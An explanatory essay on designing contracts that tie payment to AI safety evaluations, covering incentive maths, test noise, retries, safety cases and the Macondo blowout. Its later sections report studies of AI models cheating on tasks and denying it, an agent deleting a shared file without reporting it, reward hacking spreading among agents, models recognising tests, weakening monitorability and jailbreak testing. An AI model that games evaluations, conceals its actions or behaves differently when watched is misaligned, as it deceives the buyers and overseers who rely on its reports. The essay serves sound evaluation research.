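A careful developer earns 0.9 × B − $7 million on average, and a careless one earns 0.2 × B. Care is the better choice if 0.7 × B is at least $7 million, so B must be at least $10 million. In general, if care costs c, a careful developer passes with probability p1 and a careless one with probability p0, the condition is:

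B × (p1 − p0) ≥ c

Only money that depends on the evaluation result counts towards B. A $50 million contract with $5 million conditional on the evaluation gives the developer less reason to take care than a $12 million contract with the whole price conditional on it.

The pass mark also has to be set where care makes a large difference to the chance of passing. If a careless developer would pass 95 percent of the time, even perfect care adds only 5 percentage points, and B would have to be at least $140 million. B would have to be just as large if the test were so hard that a careful developer passed only 5 percent of the time and a careless one never did.

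A developer may have other reasons to take care. If carelessness would also cost it $3 million in lost sales and reputation, the gate has to make up only the remaining $4 million, so a payment of $5.7 million is enough. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* models how strong such reasons are when one provider sells access to several competing integrators. Because the provider recovers only part of what a safer model saves the integrators, it may invest less in safety than is best for the industry as a whole. The integrators would gain collectively by paying it to do more, but each negotiates its own fee, so this doesn't happen by itself. A gate could make up part of the shortfall. The model covers errors such as toxic replies and unqualified advice, but not catastrophic risks.

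### Why the buyer pays more than care costs

With B at $10 million, a careful developer collects $9 million on average, which is $2 million more than it spends on care. The buyer can't save that $2 million by cutting B to $8 million. A careful developer would then earn only $0.2 million on average after paying for care, while a careless one would earn $1.6 million, so the developer would skip the care.

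The buyer could avoid the extra cost if it could fine the developer for failing. Suppose the buyer paid $8 million for a pass and charged $2 million for a failure. A careful developer would then receive $7 million on average, exactly the cost of care, and a careless one would receive nothing on average. Under a plain payment gate, however, the developer's payment cannot fall below zero, a restriction that contract theorists call limited liability.

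As a result, the buyer will turn down some care that is worth having. Care that would save the buyer $8 million is worthwhile if it takes $7 million of work, but the buyer would have to pay $9 million on average to get it. The loss is smaller if the developer has other costs to recover from the same contract, because the extra $2 million can go towards them.

### What a noisy test costs

If the test passed every careful developer and failed every careless one, a withheld payment, B, of $7 million would be enough to make a developer take care. If careful developers instead pass 70 percent of the time and careless ones 40 percent, B has to be at least $23.3 million, because care raises the chance of collecting it by only 30 percentage points. At that minimum, a careful developer collects $16.3 million on average.

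Making a test longer makes it less noisy. Suppose a careful developer's chatbot makes a dangerous error in 1 of every 10,000 conversations, a careless developer's does so in 1 of every 1,000, and a single error means failure. In a test of 100 conversations, 99 percent of careful developers pass, but so do 90 percent of careless ones, and B must be about $82 million. With 2,000 conversations, 82 percent of careful developers and 14 percent of careless ones pass, and B falls to about $10 million. The longer test helps only with errors that the test conversations can trigger.

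A buyer might skip testing and withhold payment only if an accident happens. When accidents are rare, this is an extremely noisy test of whether the developer took care. If carelessness causes a serious accident in 1 percent of contracts and care prevents it, a careful developer always collects and a careless one still collects 99 percent of the time. The withheld payment, B, would have to be $700 million to make care worthwhile for the developer.

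Fallah and Jordan (2023), in *Contract Design With Safety Inspections*, proved a general version of this result for contracts that pay the seller a share of the value it creates. If the chance of harm is smaller than the cost of care divided by the most value the seller's work can be expected to create, the seller won't take care even if it is paid the whole value, so the buyer also has to inspect. In their model, an inspection reveals for certain whether the seller took care, and the buyer withholds payment if the seller did not. With the 1 percent accident rate, the buyer would have to inspect about 70 percent of the time if the payment were $10 million and about 34 percent of the time if it were $20 million.

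Fallah and Jordan also found that when inspections become more expensive, the best contract uses fewer of them and pays the seller more. A buyer with many suppliers may stop inspecting the ones that are costly to inspect, which gives suppliers a reason to make inspection difficult. A safety evaluation is less certain than the inspections in their model, because it examines the finished AI system and reveals the developer's care only indirectly.

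If the evaluation produces a graded score, the buyer must also decide which grades earn money. Dütting and colleagues explain that when the developer can only be careful or careless, the contract that secures care for the lowest expected payment rewards only the outcome that care makes more likely by the largest factor. Suppose half of careful developers score "excellent" but only 2 percent of careless ones do. Paying $14.6 million for "excellent" and nothing for an ordinary pass costs the buyer $7.3 million on average, compared with $9 million when any pass earns the payment. This favours strict gates, but the calculation assumes that the developer doesn't mind risk, and half the careful developers would go unpaid, which many could not afford.

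Such a contract also depends on probabilities that the buyer has to guess. If a careless developer's chance of passing is 40 percent, not the assumed 20, B has to be $14 million, and a buyer that offers $10 million gets no extra care. Dütting and colleagues describe this sensitivity as a general weakness of theoretically optimal contracts. Paying a fixed share of the value created is often more reliable when the buyer knows little about the seller's options. That share is hard to calculate for safety, though, because the buyer would have to put a value on accidents that didn't happen.

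### What free retries do

It is fair to let a developer resubmit a failed model after fixing a real fault, but resubmission also gives a careless developer more chances to pass by luck. The table extends the example with 90 and 20 percent to repeated attempts, on the assumption that attempts are free and independent.

| Attempts allowed | Careless developer passes | Careful developer passes | Smallest payment that rewards care |
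|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 90% | $10.0 million |
| 2 | 36% | 99% | $11.1 million |
| 3 | 49% | 99.9% | $13.7 million |
| 5 | 67% | Over 99.9% | $21.4 million |
| 10 | 89% | Over 99.9% | $65.2 million |

If the buyer allowed five attempts but left the payment at $10 million, a careful developer would make about $3 million and a careless one about $6.7 million.

Repeated attempts have measurably affected scores on Chatbot Arena, a website that ranks AI models by asking visitors to choose between two anonymous answers. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) describes a test in which the researchers submitted two identical copies of one model. The copies scored 1052 and 1069, with four other models ranked between them. That gap was within the margin of error, so luck could explain all of it. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1059 and 1097, with nine models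 in between. The site let some companies test many versions privately and publish only the best score, and Meta tested 27 before it released Llama 4. Several of the researchers work at Cohere, whose models compete on the site.

Chatbot Arena measures which answers people prefer, so these results don't show how noisy a safety evaluation is. But a developer that chooses the best of many attempts would gain in the same way from any test that involves luck. Singh and colleagues recommend publishing every score and capping the number of versions a company can test at once, for example at three. A contract could similarly limit the number of attempts and require the assessor to report them all.

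A developer can still learn the test when attempts are limited. If the same questions come back, a careless developer can correct just the answers it got wrong. Suppose this raises its chance of passing on the second attempt from 20 to 80 percent, while a careful developer's chance stays at 90 percent. With two attempts allowed, B has to be about $47 million, compared with $11.1 million if the assessor writes fresh questions. Fresh questions keep the second attempt as hard as the first, but a careless developer can still pass by luck, and is more likely to with each extra attempt. A contract therefore needs both fresh questions and a limit on attempts.

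If developers can retake the evaluation without limit, they all pass eventually, so the payment alone gives them no reason to take care. The buyer could also charge for each attempt, which would give them a reason because a careless developer needs five attempts on average and a careful one needs about 1.1. If each attempt costs the developer $1.8 million, a careless developer spends an average of $9 million on fees. A careful one spends the same total, with $7 million going to care and about $2 million to fees. At any higher fee, taking care costs less. The fee works like a small fine, and a long wait before each retest has a similar effect because it delays the payment.

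Allowing some retries is useful if the test is very strict. Suppose only half of careful developers and 5 percent of careless ones pass on one attempt. B must be $15.6 million with one attempt but only $9.6 million with three, because the extra attempts help the careful developer more. With an easier test, the buyer might instead require two passes in a row. In the original example, 81 percent of careful developers and only 4 percent of careless ones would pass both, so the average payment would fall from $9 million to $7.4 million.

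### Care that the test doesn't measure

These calculations treat care as a single thing that the developer either takes or doesn't. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, studied jobs with several parts, only some of which the employer can measure. Their best-known example is paying teachers by their pupils' test scores. Critics feared that teachers would concentrate on the basic skills tested and neglect curiosity, creative thinking and good writing.

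The model supports the critics under certain conditions. A worker has limited attention and will do some work without a bonus, dividing that work as the employer wishes because the worker doesn't prefer one task over another. Once the employer pays extra for the measured task, the worker shifts attention to it from everything else. If the unmeasured task is essential, a fixed wage is better than any bonus, even if the employer can measure the other task accurately and the worker doesn't mind risk.

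Contracts for home renovation seldom reward builders for finishing on time, although delays are common and disruptive. Holmstrom and Milgrom argue that a bonus for speed would draw effort away from courtesy and attention to detail, which the homeowner can't easily measure. Rewards for timely completion are common in commercial construction, where buyers can specify and check quality. Another possible explanation, they acknowledge, is that homeowners often change the design, which makes the deadline meaningless. Changes of plan cause similar trouble in turnkey drilling.

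In a milder version of the model, the best bonus depends on how much unmeasured work the measured work displaces. Let V1 be the value to the buyer of one more hour on the measured task, V2 the value of one more hour on the unmeasured task, and s the number of unmeasured hours lost for each measured hour gained. The best bonus is proportional to:

V1 − s × V2

Suppose a contract tests whether a model refuses dangerous requests but not how it behaves when it works unsupervised for weeks. If each extra hour on refusals takes half an hour from work on unsupervised behavior, and an hour of that work is worth three times as much, then each extra hour on refusals displaces work worth an hour and a half on refusals. The buyer would do better to offer no bonus for refusals. If the two kinds of work help each other, the case for a bonus gets stronger. For example, tools that engineers build to find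 bad refusals might also help them study long unsupervised tasks.

A buyer should make little of the payment depend on passing the evaluation when it covers only a small part of the safety the buyer cares about and the same people would do both the tested and the untested work. This assumes the developer would do a reasonable amount of safety work anyway, just as Holmstrom and Milgrom explicitly assume that teachers would teach some higher-level skills without a bonus. If the developer would do almost no safety work without the payment condition, removing it doesn't protect the untested work, because there is little to protect.

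An employer can encourage a task by rewarding it or by reducing the rewards for competing tasks. A buyer worried about untested hazards could therefore drop a bonus for early delivery, since such a bonus gives the developer a reason to spend less time on every kind of safety work. The buyer could also split the work between firms. In Holmstrom and Milgrom's model, it is best to give the easily measured tasks to one worker, with strong incentives, and the rest to another. For example, the buyer could pay one firm by results to build a filter that blocks dangerous requests, and pay another a fixed fee to look for problems that no test covers.

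### Contracts for AI services

Researchers have begun to apply this theory to AI, but their 2026 work concerns the quality of an AI service, especially whether the provider uses the model the customer pays for. A provider can save money by secretly sending requests to a cheaper model, and the customer can't easily tell because even a good model sometimes gives poor answers.

*Teaming Up with AI* makes the general case for paying by results. A price per token rewards long-winded answers, while a subscription rewards the provider for spending less on each answer. The chapter's example is Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, which got worse at complex engineering tasks. The tool's creator attributed the decline to letting the model decide how long to think and setting the default effort level to medium. The chapter interprets these changes as a gain for the provider at users' expense. However,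 they were also meant to make the tool respond faster, which users want, so the case is weak evidence of deliberate corner-cutting. The chapter adds that if a few providers come to dominate the market, only customers with enough market power will be able to negotiate payment by results.

In *Adaptive Contracts for Cost-Effective AI Delegation*, Saig, Garbuz and colleagues (2026) studied how a buyer can save on evaluation by starting with a cheap, rough check and paying for a thorough one only when the first result makes it worthwhile. They tested this on existing data about answers from three OpenAI models. The cheap check was whether an answer was longer than 250 characters, and the thorough one compared it with an answer from another model. Under the best contract, the buyer paid 3 cents for a long answer without further inspection, but inspected short answers and paid 47 cents for each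 one that beat the comparison. The buyer gained 14 percent more than under the best contract that didn't adapt, assuming a winning answer was worth $2.

The best time to inspect depends on the price of inspection. In a second study, based on coding tasks, the buyer ran two tests and could then pay for eight more. It was best to run the extra tests after two passes when they were cheap, after two failures when they cost more, and not at all when they cost more still. Saig and colleagues also proved that finding the best contract is computationally intractable in general, but feasible when the provider has only a few options or the two checks are independent.

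Inspecting at random seems to be cheaper still. In theory, a buyer can cut its inspection costs to almost nothing by inspecting very rarely and promising an enormous payment when an inspection goes well, but no real buyer could make that promise credibly. One of the paper's solutions is to allow an inspection only to lower the payment. This suits safety because the main purpose of inspecting more closely is to find faults.

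*Anytime Contracts for AI Services* (Velasevic, Saig and Mazumdar, 2026) considers customers who can leave whenever they like. This freedom can undermine a contract that would otherwise work. Suppose the provider is paid only if every task succeeds. A customer who leaves after the first failure never pays, so the provider has no reason to use the better model.

Paying for each success can also fail if the customer leaves after the first one. The provider then earns only one payment, so it wants to reach that success as cheaply as possible, even if that takes more attempts. On one coding benchmark, Claude Opus 4.1 solved 61 percent of tasks and the older Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved 50 percent, but Opus cost 3.4 times as much to run. The older model therefore cost little more than a third as much per success. Paying a developer for passing a safety evaluation has the same flaw if retries are free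 and unlimited, because the buyer pays once, for the first pass, however many failures came before it.

Velasevic and colleagues derived the contract that requires the smallest budget among those that work for any leaving rule. When the customer leaves, they pay a fixed sum if the results so far are at least as likely under the better model as under the cheaper one, and nothing otherwise. The sum is the better model's extra cost divided by a measure of how much the distributions of the two models' results differ, calculated for the leaving rule that makes this ratio largest. For a single pass-or-fail test, the sum is c ÷ (p1 − p0), the same $10 million as in the example above.

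A provider may have more than one way to cut corners. Sreenivas and Larson (2026), in *Contracting for LLM Delegation*, modelled a seller that secretly chooses both which model to use and how much computing to spend on each task. In their model, the seller switches models once its share of the value passes a certain threshold. In simulations based on two question-answering benchmarks, buyers and sellers that learned by trial and error ended up close to the predicted contract. Paying the seller a simple share of the value can therefore work even when it has two hidden choices.

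### From quality to safety

The mathematics doesn't depend on what the seller is hiding. A developer that skips safety work is like a provider that uses a cheap model, because each saves money and the only sign of it is a lower chance of good results. The advice about evaluation also applies fairly well here. A buyer could run an inexpensive automated test on every version and pay outside experts to attack only those that pass.

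The numbers are much harder to obtain for safety. Velasevic and colleagues could take success rates and costs from a public leaderboard, because many people have run the same models on the same tasks. Nobody has a comparable record of how often careful and careless developers pass a given safety evaluation. However, Velasevic and colleagues also offer a version of their contract that needs only a promised level of average quality, which an assessor can check as results come in. This version would suit common faults, such as bad legal advice from a chatbot, better than a rare disaster, which might not appear in the results.

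A quality test also comes closer than a safety evaluation to measuring what the buyer wants. If a coding model fixes the bug, the customer has most of what it paid for. A model that passes a safety evaluation may still be dangerous in ways the test didn't cover, and paying for a pass could draw the developer's effort away from those dangers, as Holmstrom and Milgrom warned. A developer might also train its model to do well on the test without making it safer. That would raise a careless developer's chance of passing, so the withheld payment would have to be larger to make the developer take more care.

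Finally, the customer bears most of the loss from a poor answer, but much of the harm from an unsafe model may fall on other people. Suppose carelessness would cost the buyer $5 million on average and other people $500 million. In the original example, preventing it would cost the buyer $9 million on average, so a buyer that considers only its own losses would not offer the gate.

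## What would count as passing a safety evaluation?

Two drilling crews that measure the same well with a steel tape will get almost the same depth. The results of a safety evaluation are much less stable, because they depend on which situations the testers choose, how hard they look for failures, who or what grades the model's behaviour, and where the passing threshold is set. If payment depends on passing, the contract has to specify all of these.

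### What goes into a score

Checking how a model passed an evaluation can change the result a great deal. In *Every Model Cheats*, Kouremetis (2026) gave 22 models 23 hacking exercises under three sets of instructions and audited each of the 1,518 runs. When the instructions didn't forbid cheating, the models passed 41.5 percent of the exercises on average, but 37.1 percent of those passes involved cheating, such as searching the internet for published solutions. The models honestly solved only 26.1 percent of the exercises.

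Earlier audits had found far less cheating. NIST, the US standards agency, found it in 0.3 percent of the logs from a hacking benchmark called Cybench, and another study found it in 3.4 percent of successful runs. The three figures are not strictly comparable, because the audits counted different things and may have covered different models. Still, the gap is wide enough to suggest that much of it came from how closely each auditor looked.

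Grading adds further errors, because people and AI judges can both be unreliable at spotting cheating, as Efroni notes in *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (2026). That benchmark builds known shortcuts into its coding tasks so that software can detect when a model takes one. This makes the measurement more like one taken with a steel tape, but it works only for shortcuts the designers thought of. Asking models whether they cheated is no substitute. Constantin reports in *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (2026) that when the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested five leading models on cyber tasks, all five cheated and most would not admit it.

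The choice of test situation can matter even more than the choice of grader. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking in AI Agent Swarms* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with about 20,000 AI agents, models that carry out tasks by themselves. Among agents that rarely cheated when working alone, 94 percent cheated after seeing a teammate's cheat accepted. In networks of 256 agents, 44 percent of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2 percent of the others. If an integrator sells a product built on a team of agents, testing one agent alone is therefore the wrong test.

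The parties also have to choose a threshold. The safety-testing company Gray Swan measures how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks and publishes the results in its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*. According to Faisal's *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (2026), the test has 25 scenarios in 11 simulated environments, and Gray Swan runs each variant five times. In one run, an agent that was supposed to free up shared storage deleted a large file another team was using, then finished without reporting it.

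Four models from November 2026 cheated in 0.8, 1.1, 8.0 and 18.6 percent of runs. A 1 percent threshold would pass one of them, a 10 percent threshold three, and a 20 percent threshold all four. A buyer can't tell from the scores which threshold would keep losses acceptable. The scores are averages over the 25 scenarios, so a model could reach 8 percent by cheating occasionally in many of them or by cheating every time in two. The second pattern would be much worse for a buyer whose work resembles one of those two scenarios.

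### How many clean runs are enough?

Suppose a model fails at random in a fraction p of its tasks. The chance that it gets through n independent test runs without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. Statisticians usually ask how large p could be while leaving at least a 5 percent chance of a clean result. Setting (1 − p)ⁿ equal to 0.05 and solving for p gives approximately:

p = 3 ÷ n

This is the 95 percent upper bound on the failure rate. The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. The last column of the table assumes a product that handles a million tasks a day.

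| Test runs without a failure | Upper bound on the failure rate | Daily failures at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1 in 100 | 10,000 |
| 3,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 30,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 100 |
| 3 million | 1 in 1 million | 1 |

Software can grade 30,000 short conversations quickly. If a human expert needed half an hour for each, the job would take 15,000 hours, or more than seven years of full-time work.

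The bound is higher when the test finds failures. The bank in the earlier example accepted its assistant after 3 errors in 2,000 conversations, a measured rate of 0.15 percent. The upper bound is about 0.39 percent, or 1 in 260.

A strict test can also deny payment to a developer whose model meets the intended standard. If the contract requires 30,000 clean runs, a model that fails once in 10,000 tasks has only a 5 percent chance of passing. For a 90 percent chance, the model must fail only about once in 285,000 tasks, which is nearly 30 times better than the contract is meant to require. A longer test that allows a few failures is fairer to the developer. With 91,500 runs and up to four failures allowed, the buyer gets the same assurance, and a model that fails once in about 38,000 tasks has a 90 percent chance of passing.

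These calculations assume that the runs are independent and resemble real use, but safety tests often meet neither condition. An assessor might collect 300 clean runs by putting a model in 10 situations 30 times each. If the model always fails in some kinds of situation and never in others, the repeats add no information, and the assessor has a sample of 10. The upper bound on the share of dangerous situations is then about 26 percent, not 1 percent.

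Deliberate attacks break the assumption in another way, because people who want to get past a model's safeguards choose their words for that purpose and share what works. A failure rate measured on ordinary users therefore doesn't show how well the model will resist these attacks.

### Good behaviour that stops when the test does

Some models can recognise that they are probably being tested, and may behave differently as a result. Researchers call this evaluation awareness. Before Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.2, AISI tested whether the model behaved as its developer intended. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that the model considered that it might be in such a test in 96 percent of cases.

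That figure doesn't show that the model behaved better because it suspected a test. The test could still be a fair sample if the model were just as suspicious during ordinary work, but a difference in suspicion between the two settings can distort the score. Suppose a model misbehaves in 0.1 percent of cases when it suspects a test and in 2 percent when it doesn't. If it suspects a test in 96 percent of test cases but only 20 percent of real ones, it will misbehave in about 0.18 percent of test cases and 1.6 percent of real ones. The score would make the model look about nine times safer than it is.

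AISI found that models sometimes perform differently when they are monitored, according to a Chinese news article, 凤凰网's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026). An assessor can look for signs of this in the text a model writes while it works out what to do, but that text may reveal less than it used to. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, without writing out any working. The limit for the models AISI had tested before was about 6 minutes. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) conclude in AISI's technical report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, that many of the properties that let a monitor catch misbehaviour are weakening, some faster than they had expected.

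A model may also learn to do whatever its grader rewards. In part of training, an automated grader scores the model's output, and the developer reinforces whatever scores well. As long as the grader rewards what the developer intends, a model that pursues high scores behaves just like one that pursues the developer's aims, so an ordinary test can't distinguish them.

In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) found a way to separate them. They took versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of a training run that included no safety training, and trained two copies of each on thousands of invented documents. The documents taught one copy that OpenAI's grader rewarded finishing the task while the company's leadership wanted honesty, and taught the other copy the reverse. Each copy then had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain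 editing tool, even though finishing the task meant breaking the promise.

The copies from late in training broke the promise in 87 percent of runs if they had learned that the grader rewarded finishing, and in 9 percent if they had learned that it rewarded honesty. For copies from early in training, the figures were 40 and 24 percent. A second test, in which the model could falsify a report, gave a similar pattern. These versions lacked safety training, so the rates don't describe the o3 that OpenAI released. But they show that a model can look honest mainly because it has learned that a grader rewards honesty. If a contract pays for that appearance, the good behaviour may not carry over to ungraded work.

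Training on material close to the test can raise a score without making the model much safer elsewhere. In *Teaching Claude Why* (2026), Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues used a test that puts a model in fictional situations where it could reach its goal by blackmail, sabotaging research or framing someone for a crime. They trained Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 examples of an AI resisting similar temptations, and its rate of misbehaviour on the test fell from 22 to 15 percent. The rate fell to about 3 percent when the examples also gave good reasons for resisting, and to about 1 percent with nearly three times as much of this material.

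Yet this kind of training did not reduce misbehaviour in separate automated audits. Kutasov and colleagues consider it risky because it makes the underlying problem harder to detect and does little to solve it.

A different kind of training did carry over beyond the test. The researchers wrote examples in which a person asks the AI for advice on an ethical dilemma, so the AI faces no temptation. Training on these examples matched the earlier gains on the test with one twenty-eighth as much material, and the model also did better in a broader assessment. A buyer that saw only the test score could not have told the two models apart. The better method happened to need less material, but paying for the score would give a developer no reason to look for it.

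### How well tests separate models

Even so, tests can reveal large differences between models. Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash cheated in 62.8 percent of Gray Swan's runs, compared with 0.8 percent for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, and sampling error can't plausibly explain a gap that large. That difference would be useful to a buyer choosing between the two for unsupervised office work.

Safeguards differ measurably too. According to *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, a UK government announcement, AISI's testers needed minutes to find a general way round the safety rules of one generation of models and several hours for the next, roughly a 40-fold increase. Every system they tested remained vulnerable. In a public contest that Gray Swan ran in November 2026, attackers succeeded in 0.3 percent of attempts against the strongest of 24 models and 11.4 percent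 against the weakest.

There is also some evidence that models that cheat on tests are more inclined to follow the grader's preferences in general. Højmark and colleagues examined two models that other researchers had trained to cheat, and found that both chose a coding style based on what the grader supposedly preferred more than the unmodified models did. This effect rose from 33 to 86 percentage points in one model but only from 2 to 15 in the other, so a cheating score is at best a rough guide to the wider tendency.

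Keeping questions secret, as Gray Swan does, and using new ones for each attempt make a test harder to game, but they are not enough if the new questions closely resemble the old ones. Kutasov and colleagues trained a model on scenarios structured like the test questions, but not on the questions themselves, and its score still improved much more than its general behaviour. The assessor therefore has to vary the kinds of situation as well as the wording, and should include some that the contract doesn't describe.

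Counting faults in real use is harder still to game, because the model would have to behave well in its actual work. It also makes a large sample easier to get, since a product that handles a million tasks a day gets through 30,000 in about 43 minutes. But somebody has to notice and verify the faults. Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad* collects 3,607 public reports of misbehaving AI agents and rates 121 of them as severe. The reports are unverified, and nobody knows how many tasks the agents completed without trouble, so the reports can't be used to calculate a failure rate. A contract would need the buyer's own logs and an agreed definition of an incident. Public reports are more useful as a source of new test scenarios.

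### Conditions that a contract could use today

A payment condition works best for a fault that is easy to define, common enough to measure, and specific to one application. The table applies these criteria to six properties a buyer might care about. Any result would cover only the version the assessor tested.

| Property | Could payment depend on it? | How, or why not |
|---|---|---|
| Revealing private data or moving money without permission | Yes | Software can check each simulated conversation against the buyer's own rules |
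| Cheating on work tasks | Yes | The assessor can use secret tasks with shortcuts that software can detect |
| Resistance to attacks on safeguards | Partly | The contract can set a number of hours for skilled attackers, but can't require that nobody ever succeeds |
| Dangerous skills, such as hacking | Better as a trigger for extra safeguards | The developer can't easily remove the skill without harming useful abilities |
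| Disasters rarer than one in a million tasks | No | The assessor would need about 3 million clean, realistic runs |
| Good behaviour when the model believes nobody is checking | No | A model that recognises the test may not reveal how it would behave |

A contract might require that a named team of testers find no general way past a model's safeguards in 40 hours of work. That result is measurable, and the 40-fold improvement AISI observed suggests that developers can influence it. The contract should also specify the team's size, skills and tools, because a stronger team might succeed in an afternoon.

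Tests of dangerous skills may not measure how the product on sale behaves. AISI switched off the cyber safeguards for the tests it reports in *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), so the results don't show how the models perform for the public. A contract that withheld payment because of such a result would penalise the developer for an ability that its safeguards might block.

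Cotra (2026) points out in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that researchers have not yet agreed how to measure the risk that more capable AI systems will try to undermine human control. Companies publish scores on alignment benchmarks, but a good score may only mean that training taught the model to game the test. Making payment depend on an evaluation would not give the parties a way to measure this risk. If they chose a benchmark anyway, the payment would add to the existing pressure to do well on it.

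### An argument in place of a score

Some industries that can't test every danger, such as aviation and nuclear power, have long asked for a safety case, which is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. *Safety Cases for Procurement of AI* (Nicolai, 2024), a prize-winning course project, proposes that governments use safety cases when they buy AI, and argues that they could do so without changing existing procurement frameworks.

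*A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) divides a safety case into claims, arguments and evidence. A claim is a true-or-false statement, such as "the assistant does not move money without permission". Evidence might be test results or an analysis of the design. The argument explains why the evidence supports the claim.

This can get around some of the limits of sampling. In the bank's case, the integrator could add a check that blocks any transfer until the customer enters a code sent to their phone. Suppose 3,000 clean runs indicate that the assistant attempts an unauthorised transfer in fewer than 1 in 1,000 conversations, and another 3,000 indicate that the check lets through fewer than 1 in 1,000 such attempts. Together, these 6,000 runs suggest that fewer than 1 in a million conversations end in an unauthorised transfer, which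 would otherwise take 3 million runs to show. Engineers can also inspect the check directly, because it is ordinary software.

The calculation holds only if the test attempts resemble real ones. If a fraudster can persuade customers to read out their codes, the check will fail far more often than expected from the tests. A good safety case makes this assumption explicit so that a reviewer can challenge it. It should also make explicit the assumption that a model will behave in use as it did in the test, and support it with other evidence, such as logs from a limited release.

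Lee and colleagues explain why AI fits awkwardly into this tradition. Engineers build an aircraft control system to a precise specification, and its parts behave predictably, whereas developers often discover what an AI model can do only after training it. There may be no correct answer to compare the model's output with, so some safety cases argue that the system is no worse than the people or software it replaces. That could work as a contract condition if the buyer has good records of the old system's errors.

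Putting an overall number on the risk is harder. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) drew on a workshop with 22 experts and ended with open questions about how to do it rigorously. For now, a safety case that puts the chance of a catastrophe below some precise figure deserves suspicion.

If payment depends on a safety case, the seller who writes it has a reason to leave out awkward evidence, and the buyer can avoid paying by saying it is unconvinced. Drilling contracts deal with a similar temptation by forbidding the operator from unreasonably rejecting work done by customary methods, but AI safety has few customary methods. The reviewer will therefore need some discretion, which the contract can limit by listing the required claims, the minimum evidence for each, and the permitted grounds for rejection. Those grounds might be that a claim lacks its evidence,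 that a reported result is false, or that the reviewer has found a serious way for the system to fail that the safety case doesn't address.

If nobody can yet measure a danger, the contract could require the developer to investigate it and report the findings. The buyer should then pay for a thorough report whatever its conclusion, since a developer paid only for reassuring findings has a reason not to look hard.

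## Who should decide that the test was passed?

A test can give a clear result and still lead to the wrong verdict, especially if the people reading it expect a pass and lose money by waiting. This happened on 20 April 2010 at Macondo, an oil well in the Gulf of Mexico. BP operated the well, and the contractor Transocean supplied the rig, the Deepwater Horizon, and its crew. Two BP supervisors, called well site leaders, directed the work on board, according to *The Macondo Well and the Blowout*, a chapter of the final report by the US national commission on the disaster. The *Chief Counsel's Report* (2011), by the commission's investigators, reconstructs the test.

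### The failed test at Macondo

By that afternoon, the crew had finished drilling and had cemented the last steel casing into place. The Deepwater Horizon was about to leave, and another rig would later prepare the well for production. Until then, cement at the bottom had to keep high-pressure oil and gas out of the well. The crew ran three kinds of pressure test that day. The well passed two, but only the other, the negative pressure test, could check the cement at the bottom.

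In a negative pressure test, the crew replaces some of the heavy drilling mud with lighter seawater, so the pressure inside the well falls below the pressure in the rock outside. They let out fluid until the gauge reads zero, then close the valve and watch the gauge. It stays at zero if the cement is sound, but if the pressure builds up again, oil or gas is leaking in.

On the first attempt, the crew could not get the pressure in the drill pipe below 260 pounds per square inch (psi), and it then climbed to 1,262. They found a rubber seal around the pipe leaking, tightened it and tried again. The pressure fell to zero but then rose to 773. On the third attempt it rose to 1,400. BP, Transocean and outside experts now agree that this reading showed the cement had failed.

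The people on the rig could see that the 1,400 psi reading needed an explanation. According to BP's witnesses, an experienced Transocean supervisor attributed it to a "bladder effect", in which heavy mud above the rubber seal pressed down on it and raised the pressure below. Every expert the investigators asked said no such effect exists. Even if it did, letting out the fluid would have removed the pressure. Transocean has challenged the BP witnesses' account, and its employees who were most closely involved died that night.

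One of the well site leaders had the crew repeat the test on the kill line, a separate pipe into the same well. The kill line showed no pressure for 30 minutes, while the drill pipe still showed 1,400 psi. The investigators compare the pipes to two straws in one glass of water. Both should have shown the same pressure. Something may have blocked the kill line, possibly a thick fluid that BP had used in the well to avoid disposing of it as hazardous waste. The group accepted the zero reading without explaining the 1,400 psi, and by about 8 p.m. they had decided that the well had passed. The well blew out later that evening, killing 11 men and causing the largest offshore oil spill in American history.

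### No written pass mark

Neither BP, Transocean nor the wider industry had a standard procedure for the test, and the US regulator did not require it. One written plan for the job gave only the instruction "conduct negative test". The most detailed plan, from an engineer at the company that supplied the mud, gave the volumes of fluid to pump but not the readings to expect or what to do if they looked wrong. One of the well site leaders later admitted that nobody had discussed what to do if the test failed.

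Without a pass mark, the group had no standard against which to check their belief that the cement was good. The investigators concluded that the group kept running tests and proposing explanations until they had convinced themselves. Nobody on the rig seems to have asked an engineer on shore for advice, and neither company required them to. BP's Houston office received the rig's data live, but BP did not require anyone to watch it. When an engineer there phoned the rig shortly before 9 p.m., a well site leader told him that there had been problems with the test but they had been resolved.

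The investigators recommended that a procedure for this test state the expected pressures, the criteria for passing, and the steps to take after an odd reading. A contract for an AI safety evaluation needs equivalent terms. It could also provide that an unexplained result counts as a fail until somebody outside the project accepts an explanation. Under such a rule, staff on the Macondo rig would have had to refer the 1,400 psi reading to engineers in Houston.

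### Who paid for the delay

BP paid about $533,000 a day for the rig. By the time of the blowout, the well was at least 38 days behind schedule, adding about $20 million in rig hire alone. BP had spent more than $142 million on a well it had expected to cost $96 million. The investigators listed nine decisions that increased the risk when a safer alternative was available. Seven saved time, including the decision not to look further into the test results. Almost all the witnesses denied that time or cost had put them under extra pressure. The investigators still thought it reasonable to infer that the overruns had some conscious or unconscious effect.

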